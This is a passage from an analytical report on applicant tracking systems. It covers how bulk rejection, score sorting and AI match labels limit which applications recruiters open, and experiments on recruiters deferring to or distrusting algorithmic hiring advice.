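Many systems can decline the remaining applicants once the employer has hired someone. Workday's *Steps*, an administrator's guide from March 2026, describes a step called "Decline Remaining Candidates" that an employer can add to its hiring process. When a recruiter fills the last opening, the software declines all other active applications for the job. The event history then shows "Recruiting System" in the column for the person responsible. Emerson College uses Workday this way for student jobs. When a supervisor with one position hires a student, the software closes the vacancy and declines everybody else.

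Employers have to turn this behaviour on in Oracle's products too. Oracle's *Fill a Job Requisition Automatically* describes an option that, when set to "Yes", moves the remaining active applications to "Rejected by Employer" once enough candidates reach the final hiring phase. Oracle's *Automatically Rejecting Candidate Submissions When Requisitions are Filled and/or Canceled* describes a similar setting that defaults to "No", which recruiters can override on individual vacancies. Teamtailor's *Reject a candidate's job application* describes a prompt that appears when a recruiter archives a job. The recruiter chooses one rejection reason for all the active applications and decides whether to send a message.

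An applicant ranked 300th usually loses the chance of an interview when the recruiter stops reading, perhaps weeks before the bulk rejection. The bulk rejection makes that result final and gives it a date. It also gives unread applicants the same status as those a recruiter considered and left undecided, which makes it harder to tell from the records where the recruiter stopped.

### Sorting by score

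A list sorted by score is the least explicit route to a cutoff, since it needs neither a filter nor a rejection rule. Who chooses the order depends on the product. CareerPuck's Applicant Match automatically sorts active applicants by match score, highest first, according to Cooper's guide to the software. Behance, a site where designers show their portfolios, also ranks applications automatically. With Employment Hero's *AI-powered candidate ranking for shortlisting*, the recruiter has to select "Best Match AI" from a menu. Oracle's *Redwood Experience* describes sorting by AI rating, which an employer must enable before recruiters can use it. In the HiredScore application, Workday lets an administrator choose the default sort column and direction, which recruiters can change. Tribepad instead lists the most recently modified applications first. A recruiter who never opens the sort menu will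 work through applicants in the order the vendor or administrator chose.

Oracle says sorting helps recruiters spend less time on "low-fit" applications and more on top candidates. That is reasonable if the low scores are right. But Employment Hero notes that lower-scoring candidates may still suit junior jobs that come with training, and a recruiter who stops reading the list early won't find this out. Cooper explains that CareerPuck gives 0% to anyone outside the employer's location radius, so a well-qualified payroll officer who lives just beyond it goes to the bottom of the list.

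Workstream uses a blue dot to mark each applicant whose profile nobody has viewed. The dots show the recruiter how much of the list is unread, but they don't change who is at the top.

### The chance of an interview at a given rank

The effect of all these controls depends on a simple relation:

chance of an interview at a rank = chance that the recruiter opens an application at that rank × chance of an interview once the recruiter has opened it

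Suppose a recruiter opens 95% of the applications at rank 10 but only 2% of those at rank 300, and invites one in five of the applicants whose applications are opened, whatever their rank. The chance of an interview is then 19% at rank 10 and 0.4% at rank 300. The applicant at rank 10 is almost 50 times as likely to get an interview, even though the recruiter would judge both applications equally favourably once opened. A sorted list usually reduces the chance of being opened more gradually than a threshold, which reduces it to zero for everyone below it.

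The second part of the relation can also vary with rank. People near the top may be better qualified, and a recruiter who sees a high score may read the résumé more generously. A high interview rate at the top therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from position alone; measuring that takes an experiment. The relation also assumes that nobody gets an interview unless a recruiter opens their résumé, so an employer that advances some applicants automatically has to count them separately.

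### How far a recruiter reads

Reading depth is the number of applications that a recruiter opens before stopping. The recruiter in the example has 400 applications but needs only eight acceptable people. If one in five of the applications is acceptable, the expected reading depth is

8 ÷ (1/5) = 40

If a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications in a sorted list of 400, at two minutes each, the work takes 80 minutes instead of 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the other 360 applications go unread.

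Forty is an average. If each application has the same independent one-in-five chance of being acceptable, the standard deviation is about 13, and the recruiter will stop between ranks 27 and 53 roughly 70% of the time. The recruiter opens rank 60, for example, only if fewer than eight of the first 59 applicants were acceptable. The table shows this calculation for several ranks.

| Rank | Chance of being opened | Chance of an interview once opened | Chance of an interview |
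|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 47% | 20% | 9% |
| 60 | 7% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 20% | 0.1% |

All the applicants in the table are equally likely to satisfy the recruiter. Those further down have a worse chance only because the recruiter has probably stopped before reaching them. The effective cutoff is the rank below which recruiters almost never open an application. Here it is between 60 and 80, further down the list than the average stopping point of 40.

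Small differences in score matter a lot in this part of the list. In the earlier bell-curve example, 40th place corresponds to a score of about 81.7 and 60th place to about 78.5. A drop of about three points, which may be just noise, can therefore cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 9% to 1.5%. Ranks can also change while the vacancy is open, because new applicants may score higher and because Greenhouse recalculates the scores of all candidates still in the first review stage whenever the employer changes the criteria.

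How far down the list a recruiter reads depends heavily on what share of the applications are acceptable. In the next table, only the acceptance rate changes. The recruiter still needs eight people and spends two minutes on each application.

| Acceptable applications | Expected reading depth | Reading time | Unread out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 16 | 32 minutes | 384 |
| 1 in 5 | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 360 |
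| 1 in 10 | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 320 |
| 1 in 20 | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 240 |

If only one applicant in 50 were acceptable, a pool of 400 would contain about eight acceptable people. The recruiter would have to read nearly all the applications, and in a little under half of such pools would still find fewer than eight.

When the score is more accurate, the recruiter reads fewer applications before filling the eight places. Suppose 80 of the 400 applicants are acceptable. If the order carries no information, one in five of the applications the recruiter reads is acceptable, so the recruiter stops after about 40. If a good score raises that rate to one in two near the top of the list, the recruiter stops after about 16. In both cases, 72 acceptable people miss out. An employer that buys better matching should therefore expect recruiters to open fewer applications and the score to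 determine more of the outcome.

If the acceptance rate stays the same, the recruiter reads the same number of résumés however many people apply. If that number is 40, 80% of résumés go unread with 200 applicants, 90% with 400, and 96% with 1,000. Doubling the pool from 200 to 400 halves the average chance that an applicant's résumé is opened, from 20% to 10%. If the additional applicants are mostly unsuitable and the list is in random order, the acceptance rate falls and the recruiter has to read more. If the software puts those applicants at the bottom, the recruiter may not notice that they applied.

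Lack of time can end the reading sooner. At two minutes each, the recruiter can read 30 applications in an hour and expects to find six acceptable people. The recruiter must then accept only six, lower the standard or find another 20 minutes. As a rule of thumb, reading depth is the smallest of three numbers: the number of applicants, the number of people needed divided by the acceptance rate, and the time available divided by the time per application.

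A recruiter with 13 vacancies like this one, close to the average that Gem reported, would need about 173 hours, or more than four 40-hour weeks, to read every application. Finding eight acceptable people for each vacancy would take a little over 17 hours in total. A policy that tells recruiters to read every application will probably fail if it leaves their workload unchanged.

### Choosing the best or stopping at good enough

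*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) formally models the order in which a person screens candidates. The model is based on four months the researchers spent with the human-resources department of a large European company, interviewing and shadowing the staff who screened applications. The researchers worked most closely with five officers who recruited for technical jobs. Most vacancies attracted hundreds of applications, and the officers aimed to spend one minute on each application. They could sort the applications by the platform's options, such as last name. The officers sometimes searched the whole list and sometimes only part of it, mainly looking for people who met the minimum requirements.

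The model compares two ways of selecting k people. In the first, which Alvarez and colleagues call "best-k", the screener scores everyone using their own judgement, not the software's scores, and selects the k people whose scores have the largest sum. In the second, "good-k", the screener goes down the list, takes the first k people who reach a minimum score, and stops. A good-k selection starts with k points and loses one for each chosen person who was listed below an equally eligible, unchosen member of the same group. The screener keeps all k points by taking suitable people in list order.

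Suppose the minimum score is 70 out of 100, and the recruiter would give 71 to the payroll applicant in fifth place and 95 to the one in 300th place. Under good-k, the fifth-place applicant gets an interview and the recruiter never learns about the one in 300th place. Under best-k, the 300th-place applicant almost certainly gets an interview and the fifth-place applicant probably doesn't.

Alvarez and colleagues simulated both reading everyone and stopping early, using 10,000 random pools for each setting, mostly with 120 candidates and six places. When many candidates were strong and the order was random, stopping early still produced a group with high total scores, but usually not the same people as reading everyone. The employer therefore loses little by stopping early, but a strong candidate near the end of the list has no chance of being selected. This helps explain why an employer may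 see no problem with its process, since the people it interviews are good.

The simulations also support sorting by quality. When the list ran perfectly from best to worst, good-k and best-k chose the same people. Even a moderate correlation between place and quality, of magnitude 0.5, brought their total scores close together. But Alvarez and colleagues measured this correlation using each candidate's true score, which an employer doesn't have. If an ATS puts people first because their résumés repeat the job posting, the result offers little support for its ranking.

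Reading the whole list can also lead to worse choices. Alvarez and colleagues added a human-like screener who tires at a steady rate while scoring candidates from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the screener's random error grows by 0.005 with each candidate, so it reaches 0.2 at the 41st and about 0.6 at the 120th. In pools with few strong candidates, this screener chose better people by stopping early than by reading everyone, provided the minimum score was at least 0.5. In another version, tiredness also makes the screener harsher, and the 41st candidate scores 0.2 lower than deserved on average.

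Alvarez and colleagues assumed these rates of fatigue rather than measuring them. An error of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the last judgements almost worthless, which seems too pessimistic for a recruiter who can take breaks. They acknowledge that their choices limit the results, and suggest modelling a screener who rests. The direction of the effect is plausible, but an employer can't use the simulation to work out how many applications its own recruiters can review before they become unreliable.

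The two methods have different consequences for fairness. Alvarez and colleagues define group fairness as filling a set share of the places from a protected group, and individual fairness as evaluating similar people similarly. A tired screener can meet the quota and still treat two identical candidates differently because one came later. Alvarez and colleagues consider a screener who never tires fair to individuals under both methods. Their definition is generous for good-k, because the later of two identical candidates may not be evaluated at all.

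A quota can make a recruiter read further down the list for one group than for another. Suppose an employer reserves four of the eight interview places for a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and one in five people in each group is acceptable. If the recruiter follows the good-k procedure, they fill the four places for other applicants after about 25 applications. They then read only applications from the group, continuing to about the 100th application on the list to fill the four reserved places.

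The model also assumes that a candidate's place in the list is unrelated to group membership. This may hold for a random order, but the language model experiments in the previous section found group differences in scores. If one group's scores in the payroll example averaged three points lower with the same spread, about 6.5% of its members would score above 81.7, compared with 10% of everyone else. A recruiter who always stopped at that score would open proportionally a third fewer applications from that group than from everyone else, even if the recruiter judged every application fairly.

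## How much an applicant's place in the list matters

The calculations in the previous section assumed a position effect, a change in an applicant's chances caused only by their place in the list. The best evidence on this effect comes from online freelance marketplaces, which record each step as employers hire people for remote work such as programming or design.

### An experiment that moved applicants to the top

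*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment that one large marketplace ran from 8 September to 13 October 2021. The experiment covered 106,788 employers and about 3.67 million applications to 167,322 jobs. The marketplace gives each employer an ATS in which an algorithm orders the applications. Each entry shows the applicant's name, photograph, past earnings on the site and a snippet of the cover letter. A "Best Match" label marks the applicants the algorithm recommends.

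During the experiment, workers could bid for the top three places in the list, using coins that cost $0.15 each. The marketplace randomly assigned each employer to one of four versions of the list.

| Version of the list | Employers | Winning bidders at the top | "Highly Interested" label on bidders | "Best Match" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37,417 | No | No | Yes |
| Top places only | 15,917 | Yes | No | Yes |
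| Top places and label | 37,616 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top places and label, no recommendations | 15,838 | Yes | Yes | No |

An employer who hovered over the "Highly Interested" label learned that the worker had paid to get noticed. Workers didn't know which version an employer had, so there is no reason to expect that the four groups attracted different bidders. If bidders did better with one version than with another, it was because of what the employer saw.

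Where the list was left unchanged, a winning bid didn't affect what the employer saw, yet employers interviewed 13.4% of winning bidders and 7.4% of other applicants. Their place in the list can't explain this difference. Stronger workers bid more often, and workers also seem to have bid for the jobs that suited them best or put more effort into those applications. A researcher who only compared the top of a list with the rest would have mistaken this difference for an effect of rank.

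Employers given the "top places only" version saw the bidders first but had no sign that anyone had paid, so comparing this version with the unchanged list shows the effect of rank. The table gives the rates from the simplest version of the analysis.

| Outcome | Unchanged list | Top places only |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bidders who got an interview | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Other applicants who got an interview | 7.4% | 6.9% |
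| Winning bidders whom employers hired | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Other applicants whom employers hired | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The gap between bidders and other applicants widened by 2.5 percentage points for interviews and 0.9 points for hires. In their preferred analysis, which also allowed for differences between workers and between jobs, Filippas and colleagues found that it widened by 2.7 points for interviews and 1 point for hires. They report these as increases of 20.3% and 32.5% from rank alone. These figures include the other applicants' loss as well as the bidders' gain. In the table, the bidders' own gain is about 2 points for interviews and 0.7 for hires.

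Adding the "Highly Interested" label brought the total increase in hires to 40.8%. Rank therefore accounted for about 80% of the effect and the label for about 20%. When the marketplace also removed its "Best Match" labels, the increase was 41.5%, statistically indistinguishable from 40.8%. Employers evidently followed the order of the list whether or not it included recommendations.

### Who lost, and what employers noticed

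The other applicants had done nothing differently, but their chance of getting hired fell by about 13%, from 1.5% to 1.3%. Their chance of an interview fell by about 7%. The fall in interviews is less well supported, because it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after adjusting for differences between workers.

Employers made about 0.6 hires per job with the unchanged list, and none of the other versions detectably changed that number. Some applicants in the top places got work that would otherwise have gone to others.

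Filippas and colleagues also found no detectable change in how long employers took to hire, how much they spent or how they rated the people they hired. This evidence is fairly strong because it compares randomly assigned employers. A separate comparison of bidders and non-bidders after hiring is less precise. With the "top places only" version, bidders' relative earnings from a job were about 20% lower than with the unchanged list, but the margin of error includes no difference. The changed order may therefore have harmed employers, but any harm was too small or too variable to detect.

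The marketplace sells the coins, so it has an interest in the results. One of the paper's four authors works there and writes under a pen name. According to the paper, the marketplace did not review it beforehand.

### A label for applicants just above a line

Filippas and colleagues had data on interviews and hires, but not on how employers reviewed or shortlisted applications. *Small numbers bargaining in the age of big data*, an earlier study by Barach, Kaul and colleagues, does have data on which applications employers opened. It uses records from a large freelance marketplace from March to May 2016. The marketplace's algorithm gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and put the highest scores at the top of the list. Applicants who scored 0.50 or more also got a "recommended" label, but neither employers nor applicants saw the scores themselves.

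An applicant who scores 0.501 is practically the same as one who scores 0.499, but only the first has the label. If employers treat the two very differently, the label is the likely reason. Researchers call this a regression-discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff. The design would fail if applicants could push their scores just past 0.50, but Barach and colleagues found no unusual cluster of scores there. They also compared applicants for the same job and held place in the list constant, so their results show the effect of the label and not of rank.

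The full sample had 1.5 million applications to 125,300 jobs, or about 12 per job. The main analysis used 53,134 jobs that had at least one recommended applicant and some applicants with scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

Just below the line, employers opened 26% of applications. The label raised this by 10 percentage points, or 38%. Once an employer had opened an application, the label mattered much less, adding 1.7 percentage points to an interview rate of about 24%. The paper reports this as an increase of about 5%, although its figures give 7%. Among interviewed applicants, the label had no detectable effect on who got the job.

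Overall, the label raised the chance of getting hired by about 60%, from 1.5% to 2.4%, mostly because labeled applications were more likely to be opened. In an earlier version of the study, *Search and Signaling on an Online Labor Market*, Lu (2018) estimated the total effect at about 50% and attributed 70% of it to the greater chance of being viewed.

Experienced employers relied on the label less. For those who had filled more than about 15 jobs on the site, its effect on whether they opened an application was roughly half as large as for newcomers. The effect was also smaller for jobs that asked for a specific skill.

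The label resembles the top band in an ATS. A recruiter who sees "strong match" beside one payroll applicant and "good match" beside another can't tell whether their scores differ by 20 points or by a fraction of one. The freelance data suggest that the bands can determine which application the recruiter opens, even when the two applicants are almost identical.

### Why this pattern looks like a first-stage filter

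A first-stage filter changes the chance that an employer opens an application, but not how the employer judges the applicant later. Filippas and colleagues found that top places in the list helped people get interviews but had no detectable effect on who was hired among those interviewed. Employers in both studies showed no preference for applicants with a top place or a label when choosing among the people they had interviewed, which suggests that they hadn't taken either as strong evidence of ability.

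Employers rarely hire people whose applications they haven't opened. In the study by Barach and colleagues, employers had not opened the applications of just 1.8% of the people they hired.

Barach and colleagues explain this more favourably, arguing that employers sensibly use the algorithm for general screening, where it has more data than they do, and rely on their own judgement to find someone who suits the firm. Employers also learn far more from an interview than from a label, so even a useful label might carry little weight by then. This may well be a reasonable way to save time, but an applicant just below the line is still less likely to reach the stage at which the employer uses its own judgement.

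Comparisons at later stages are also less reliable than those at the start. An employer who opens an application without a label may have noticed something promising in the short entry on the list. The unlabelled applicants who get through could therefore be stronger than average, which would hide some of the label's remaining influence.

In the sponsored-application experiment, hires rose by 32.5% but interviews by only 20.3%. If every hire had followed an interview and rank had no influence after that, the two figures should have been about the same. The difference may be because some employers hired people near the top of the list without interviewing them. About 30% of the hires in the study by Barach and colleagues happened without an interview on the site.

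Neither study shows how a visible score affects a recruiter's opinion of a résumé that is already open, which is a question about deference.

### Filters that remove good applicants

Search filters take effect even before rank does because they hide some applicants from the employer. Barach's *Filtering the labor pool* reports an experiment that randomly gave some employers in a large online labour market access to candidate filters. Those employers interviewed 3.4% fewer applicants.

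Barach used a machine-learning algorithm to estimate aspects of applicants' quality that employers couldn't see. By this measure, employers with filters interviewed 28.9% fewer lower-quality applicants per job, but also 36.9% fewer high-quality ones. The total number interviewed fell by only 3.4%, which could happen if both groups were small or if employers interviewed more people of middling quality.

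Barach's explanation is that filters lead employers to concentrate on common, easily visible signals. A payroll officer with an unusual career might do the job very well and still fail a filter for job title. When many employers filter for the same signals, they also compete for the same people. Among employers who actually used the filters, applicants were 8.9% more likely to reject an offer, and agreed wages were 2.5% higher. He calls this evidence suggestive, and employers who choose to use filters may differ from those who don't. The result on quality also depends on how good the algorithm's estimates are.

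Lu describes what may be the same experiment, a trial from November 2016 to February 2017 of filters that helped employers search the marketplace for freelancers to invite. Employers contacted 12% more people but didn't make more hires overall. They hired more of the people they had invited and fewer of those who had applied on their own. An applicant can therefore lose out because the recruiter's attention has moved to another list, even if the applicant's own rank hasn't changed.

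Lu's results on the quality of the work are more favourable to filters, because employers who had them got better job outcomes. At least half of that improvement came from avoiding poorly matched applicants. Together, the findings suggest that filters can prevent some bad hires but also hide good candidates.

### How far down employers read

Few published data directly measure how far recruiters read down a list of applicants, though it is often claimed that they rarely read past the top results. The closest data come from Jobs on Facebook, a job board mainly for full-time positions that didn't require a college education. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021), in *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*, took a 5% sample of the vacancies posted there between March and August 2019. They compared applications to the same vacancy by order of arrival and allowed for how long the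 vacancy had been open.

Employers were less likely to open later applications and to contact or interview the people who sent them. The interview rate for these applications was more than 65% lower. The sample included vacancies with more than 200 applications. Much of the interview data is missing because many employers never recorded their interviews on the site, and the average recorded interview rate was only 1.3%.

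Order of arrival differs from rank by score. Bhole and colleagues warn that better applicants may apply sooner, which would make early arrival look more valuable than it is. An employer may also have reviewed applications, or even filled the job, before the later ones arrived. The data are consistent with employers stopping partway through a list, but they can't show that this caused the whole decline.

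Data from the same job board also provide evidence against the strongest form of the claim. In a related sample, employers opened 57% of applications. This average doesn't show how much of the longest lists they read, since some vacancies received fewer than five applications and others more than 100. How much employers read also varies between settings. On the freelance marketplace that Barach and colleagues studied, they opened only about a quarter of the applications just below the line.

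Public click logs from corporate applicant tracking systems seem hard to find, as do eye-tracking studies of recruiters reading a ranked list. College Recruiter estimates that recruiters read the top ten or twenty out of a hundred. That may be right for many employers, but none of these data confirm it.

### From 20 applications to 400

Before the sponsored-application experiment began, jobs on the marketplace attracted an average of 20 applications and a median of 13. An employer could read 20 applications in 40 minutes at two minutes each, yet their order still affected who got an interview. Order probably also matters when a recruiter has 400 applications, which would take more than 13 hours to read at that pace.

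The size of the effect in the experiment doesn't carry over to the payroll example. Eight interviews for 400 applicants give an average chance of 2%, which a 20.3% increase would raise to only 2.4%. The reading model in the previous section implied a much larger difference, with a 20% chance at rank 1 and 0.1% at rank 80. We can't tell from the experiment which estimate is more accurate, because it compared the top three places with all the others. It doesn't show how an applicant's chances change from rank 20 to rank 40, or where the effective cutoff lies.

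An applicant's place may matter more in a long list, because a recruiter is less likely to have time to reach the 300th applicant than the tenth. But a professional recruiter who needs eight people to interview may read further than a freelance employer, who usually needs one person for a short task. In the study by Barach and colleagues, 85% of employers were individuals or businesses with fewer than ten people. Labels also influenced experienced employers less, which suggests that professional recruiters might depend on them less.

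The effect of a top place also depends on how applicants get there. In the sponsored-application experiment, the workers who chose to bid were already stronger applicants. A weak applicant might gain less from a top place, because an employer can open the application and reject it in seconds. In an ATS, the software determines who goes to the top and often displays a score or band beside the name. The combined effect of the place and the score or band could be larger or smaller than the sum of the effects in these studies.

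An employer with a list of 400 applicants can reasonably assume that some would get an interview if the software ranked them higher, mostly in place of other applicants. It can't work out from freelance data how many people this affects or how many applications its recruiters leave unopened. It would need to count the unopened applications in its own logs and run a test that changes the order to find out how many interviews depend on rank.

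## Whether recruiters judge independently once they see a score

When a recruiter opens the payroll applicant's résumé, a score of 82 or the words "strong match" may appear beside it. Two separate assessments support the decision if the recruiter weighs the evidence and would have reached the same conclusion without the score, but only one does if the recruiter defers to the software, adopting its recommendation instead of judging independently.

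Psychologists distinguish two opposite errors in how people use automated advice. Automation bias is following the advice even when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experiments on hiring have found both, sometimes in the same group of people.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview with the help of simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth had a work history in a different occupation. All five had men's names.

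Participants chose once without AI advice and then three times with it. In one round, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In another, it favoured one group at rates that Wilson and colleagues had mostly taken from tests of real embedding models. In the most biased round, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants who ignored the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so each choice showed a preference.

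Without advice, participants favoured White candidates in about 49% of choices for high-status jobs. This share rose to 90% when the AI recommended both White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended both non-White ones. When the AI was moderately biased towards White candidates, it favoured them 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. For low-status jobs, participants agreed with the severely biased AI about 85% of the time.

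The participants gave up little by following the advice, because the recommended candidates were as good as the others. Someone who couldn't choose between them could reasonably use the recommendation as a tiebreaker. But many of these decisions together produced a racial preference that the participants had not shown on their own. The experiment doesn't test whether people would accept a clearly worse candidate on the AI's advice, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one.

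The participants were also not professional recruiters, and some paid little attention. Wilson and colleagues excluded 15% of the original trials, those in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. The AI gave yes-or-no recommendations, so the results may not carry over exactly to a score out of 100.

Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to reduce the effect. The test is a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Among the participants who took it, choices that went against the usual stereotypes rose by up to 13%. The evidence is weak, because none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so by reminding them about stereotypes.

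The AI's recommendations could influence even participants who thought little of them. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but were strongly influenced by severe bias that went against them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias more easily.

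### Better software, less careful recruiters

In an earlier working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software-engineering job and told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check each decision against the person's test result. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

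Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, which were right in over 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases. He told the recruiters how accurate their version was and let them practise with feedback. The table shows his estimates for the 32 applications that followed, excluding recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiter followed the AI | Time per application | Recruiter's accuracy |
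|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |

Recruiters with the weakest AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others and followed the advice much less often. Dell'Acqua concludes that good software can make people careless and that people may make better decisions with a less accurate tool.

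His formal model explains why. Suppose careful reading takes effort C, measured on the same scale as the benefit of a correct decision. The recruiter reads carefully only if the probability that the candidate is suitable, given the AI's signal, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter will carefully read the application of a candidate the AI rates 60% likely to be suitable, but will accept a candidate rated 90% without doing so. A more accurate AI gives more ratings near 0 or 100%, so the recruiter reads fewer applications carefully and misses the AI's remaining errors. For simplicity, the model assumes that careful reading always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and the recruiters without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

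The evidence for lower effort is stronger than the evidence for worse decisions. Recruiters with the 75% AI and those with the 85% AI had practically the same yes-or-no accuracy (p ≈ 0.5). Those with the 75% AI did better only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, and the difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application didn't differ detectably between the groups.

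The table also shows recruiters relying on the AI too little, even though Dell'Acqua had told them how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right in only 74% of cases, so the employer would have done better on this task by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI departed from its advice in 15% of cases and were almost always wrong to do so.

### Distrust in surveys and in practice

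French professionals also said they preferred human advice. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 people involved in selecting staff to compare two fictitious résumés for a human-resources manager position, one a better fit than the other. Some participants saw no recommendation, while others saw one that was attributed to either an algorithm or a recruitment expert and favoured either the better or the worse résumé.

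On a nine-point scale, participants rated their trust in the expert's advice at about 7.1 and in the algorithm's at about 6.6, but they were much less resistant to the algorithm in their decisions. Without advice, they scored the better résumé higher by an average of about 0.5 points out of ten. When the algorithm recommended the worse résumé, they scored that one about 0.2 points higher. When the expert recommended the worse résumé, they still scored the better one about 0.3 points higher. The difference between the two sources is too uncertain to establish that an algorithm's errors do more damage than a person's.

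Participants trusted the algorithm about equally whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that many didn't notice its mistake. The résumés may have been hard to tell apart, since only 62.5% of pilot participants without advice ranked the better one first. People who had used such software before trusted it slightly less, but general distrust of algorithms doesn't help a recruiter who can't see what is wrong with a particular recommendation.

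*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested whether professionals would resist a tool they knew could discriminate. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The human-resources group chose between pairs of applicants for a number-adding task, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some had no AI, some used a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and some used a "fair" one that left them out. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

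Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants were as likely to follow it as the fair AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Human review therefore failed to correct the generic AI's bias and weakened the benefit of the fair AI.

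The European Commission's policy-research team, the EU Policy Lab, has published two compatible descriptions of this experiment. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the participants "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair systems equally often. Participants could have often disregarded both systems and still followed them at the same rate.

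Applicants can distrust algorithms too. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed job recommendations to 4,534 students at a US university. The emails attributed the recommendation to an AI, to the employer or to nobody. Naming an AI reduced the share who clicked on the job by 2.3 percentage points, or 28% of the average click rate of 8.2%. Naming the employer made no detectable difference. The experiment suggests that telling people about the software can change who applies, but it doesn't show how recruiters respond to a score.

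Evidence on how often employers override software shortlists in real hiring is scarce. A January 2026 seminar abstract from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a study co-authored by Barbareschi and Miserocchi of over 250,000 applications from Restworld, an Italian job-matching platform for restaurants and hotels. When the platform moved from human to AI-supported shortlisting, more applicants were shortlisted, and interview and hiring rates rose for both natives and migrants. Employers evidently didn't reject the new shortlists wholesale, but these results don't show whether they judged each applicant independently. According to the abstract, experiments on employers' trust were still under way, including one that varies whether employers can see the algorithm's recommendation.

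### Why recruiters might follow one score and reject another

These studies disagree partly because some measure attitudes and others measure decisions. A recruiter can distrust algorithms in principle and still follow a recommendation when two résumés look similar. To reject it, the recruiter needs a reason to think the other applicant is better, and may not have one after reading both résumés quickly.

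How good recruiters expect the software to be probably matters too. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study followed the advice less when he told them it was less accurate. But Wilson and colleagues found that the advice could influence even people who thought it was poor, so an employer can't rely on sceptical staff to cancel out a tool's errors.

Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but these experiments don't test it directly. Participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* had less than a minute for each résumé. Dell’Acqua's recruiters could spend longer than the 20 or 30 seconds they typically took, but most of those with the better tools didn't. The recruiter in the payroll example has two minutes per application, but more time doesn't ensure that people will question the score.

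Studies conflict on whether recruiters' experience affects how well they use AI advice. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the gains with the weakest AI, but did worse than less experienced ones with the better versions. He attributes this to their relying more on their own judgement, which helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is good. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but few of their participants are likely to have had as much of it as Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters.

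Accountability could make recruiters more or less likely to follow the score. If an employer asks for a written reason only when a recruiter rejects the software's recommendation, following it is easier. Asking for a reason in both cases might encourage more careful reading. The bonuses in Dell'Acqua's experiment rewarded correct decisions, but a working recruiter seldom finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done well. In follow-up interviews, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a recruiter who believes management trusts the score may hesitate to challenge it.

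The order in which recruiters see the score and the résumé may also matter. A recruiter who sees a score of 82 first may look for strengths that justify it, whereas one who has already judged the résumé can treat the score as a second opinion. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues and by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, participants saw the advice together with the résumés, so neither experiment tests the effect of delaying the score.

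### The argument over human oversight

Critics of human oversight argue that adding a reviewer can make a faulty tool more acceptable without making it more accurate. The employer can say that a person made every decision, and regulators and applicants may examine the software less closely. Wilson and colleagues note that systems with a human reviewer often get less scrutiny than fully automated ones. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary on their experiment, they argue that rules requiring a human in the process don't solve the problem, because people could not adequately identify and correct the AI's bias.

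Even a recruiter who judges completely independently of the score can correct the software's errors only in the résumés they read. They can reject someone the software ranked too high, but if they stop reading before 300th place, they won't see a good payroll officer whom the software wrongly ranked there.

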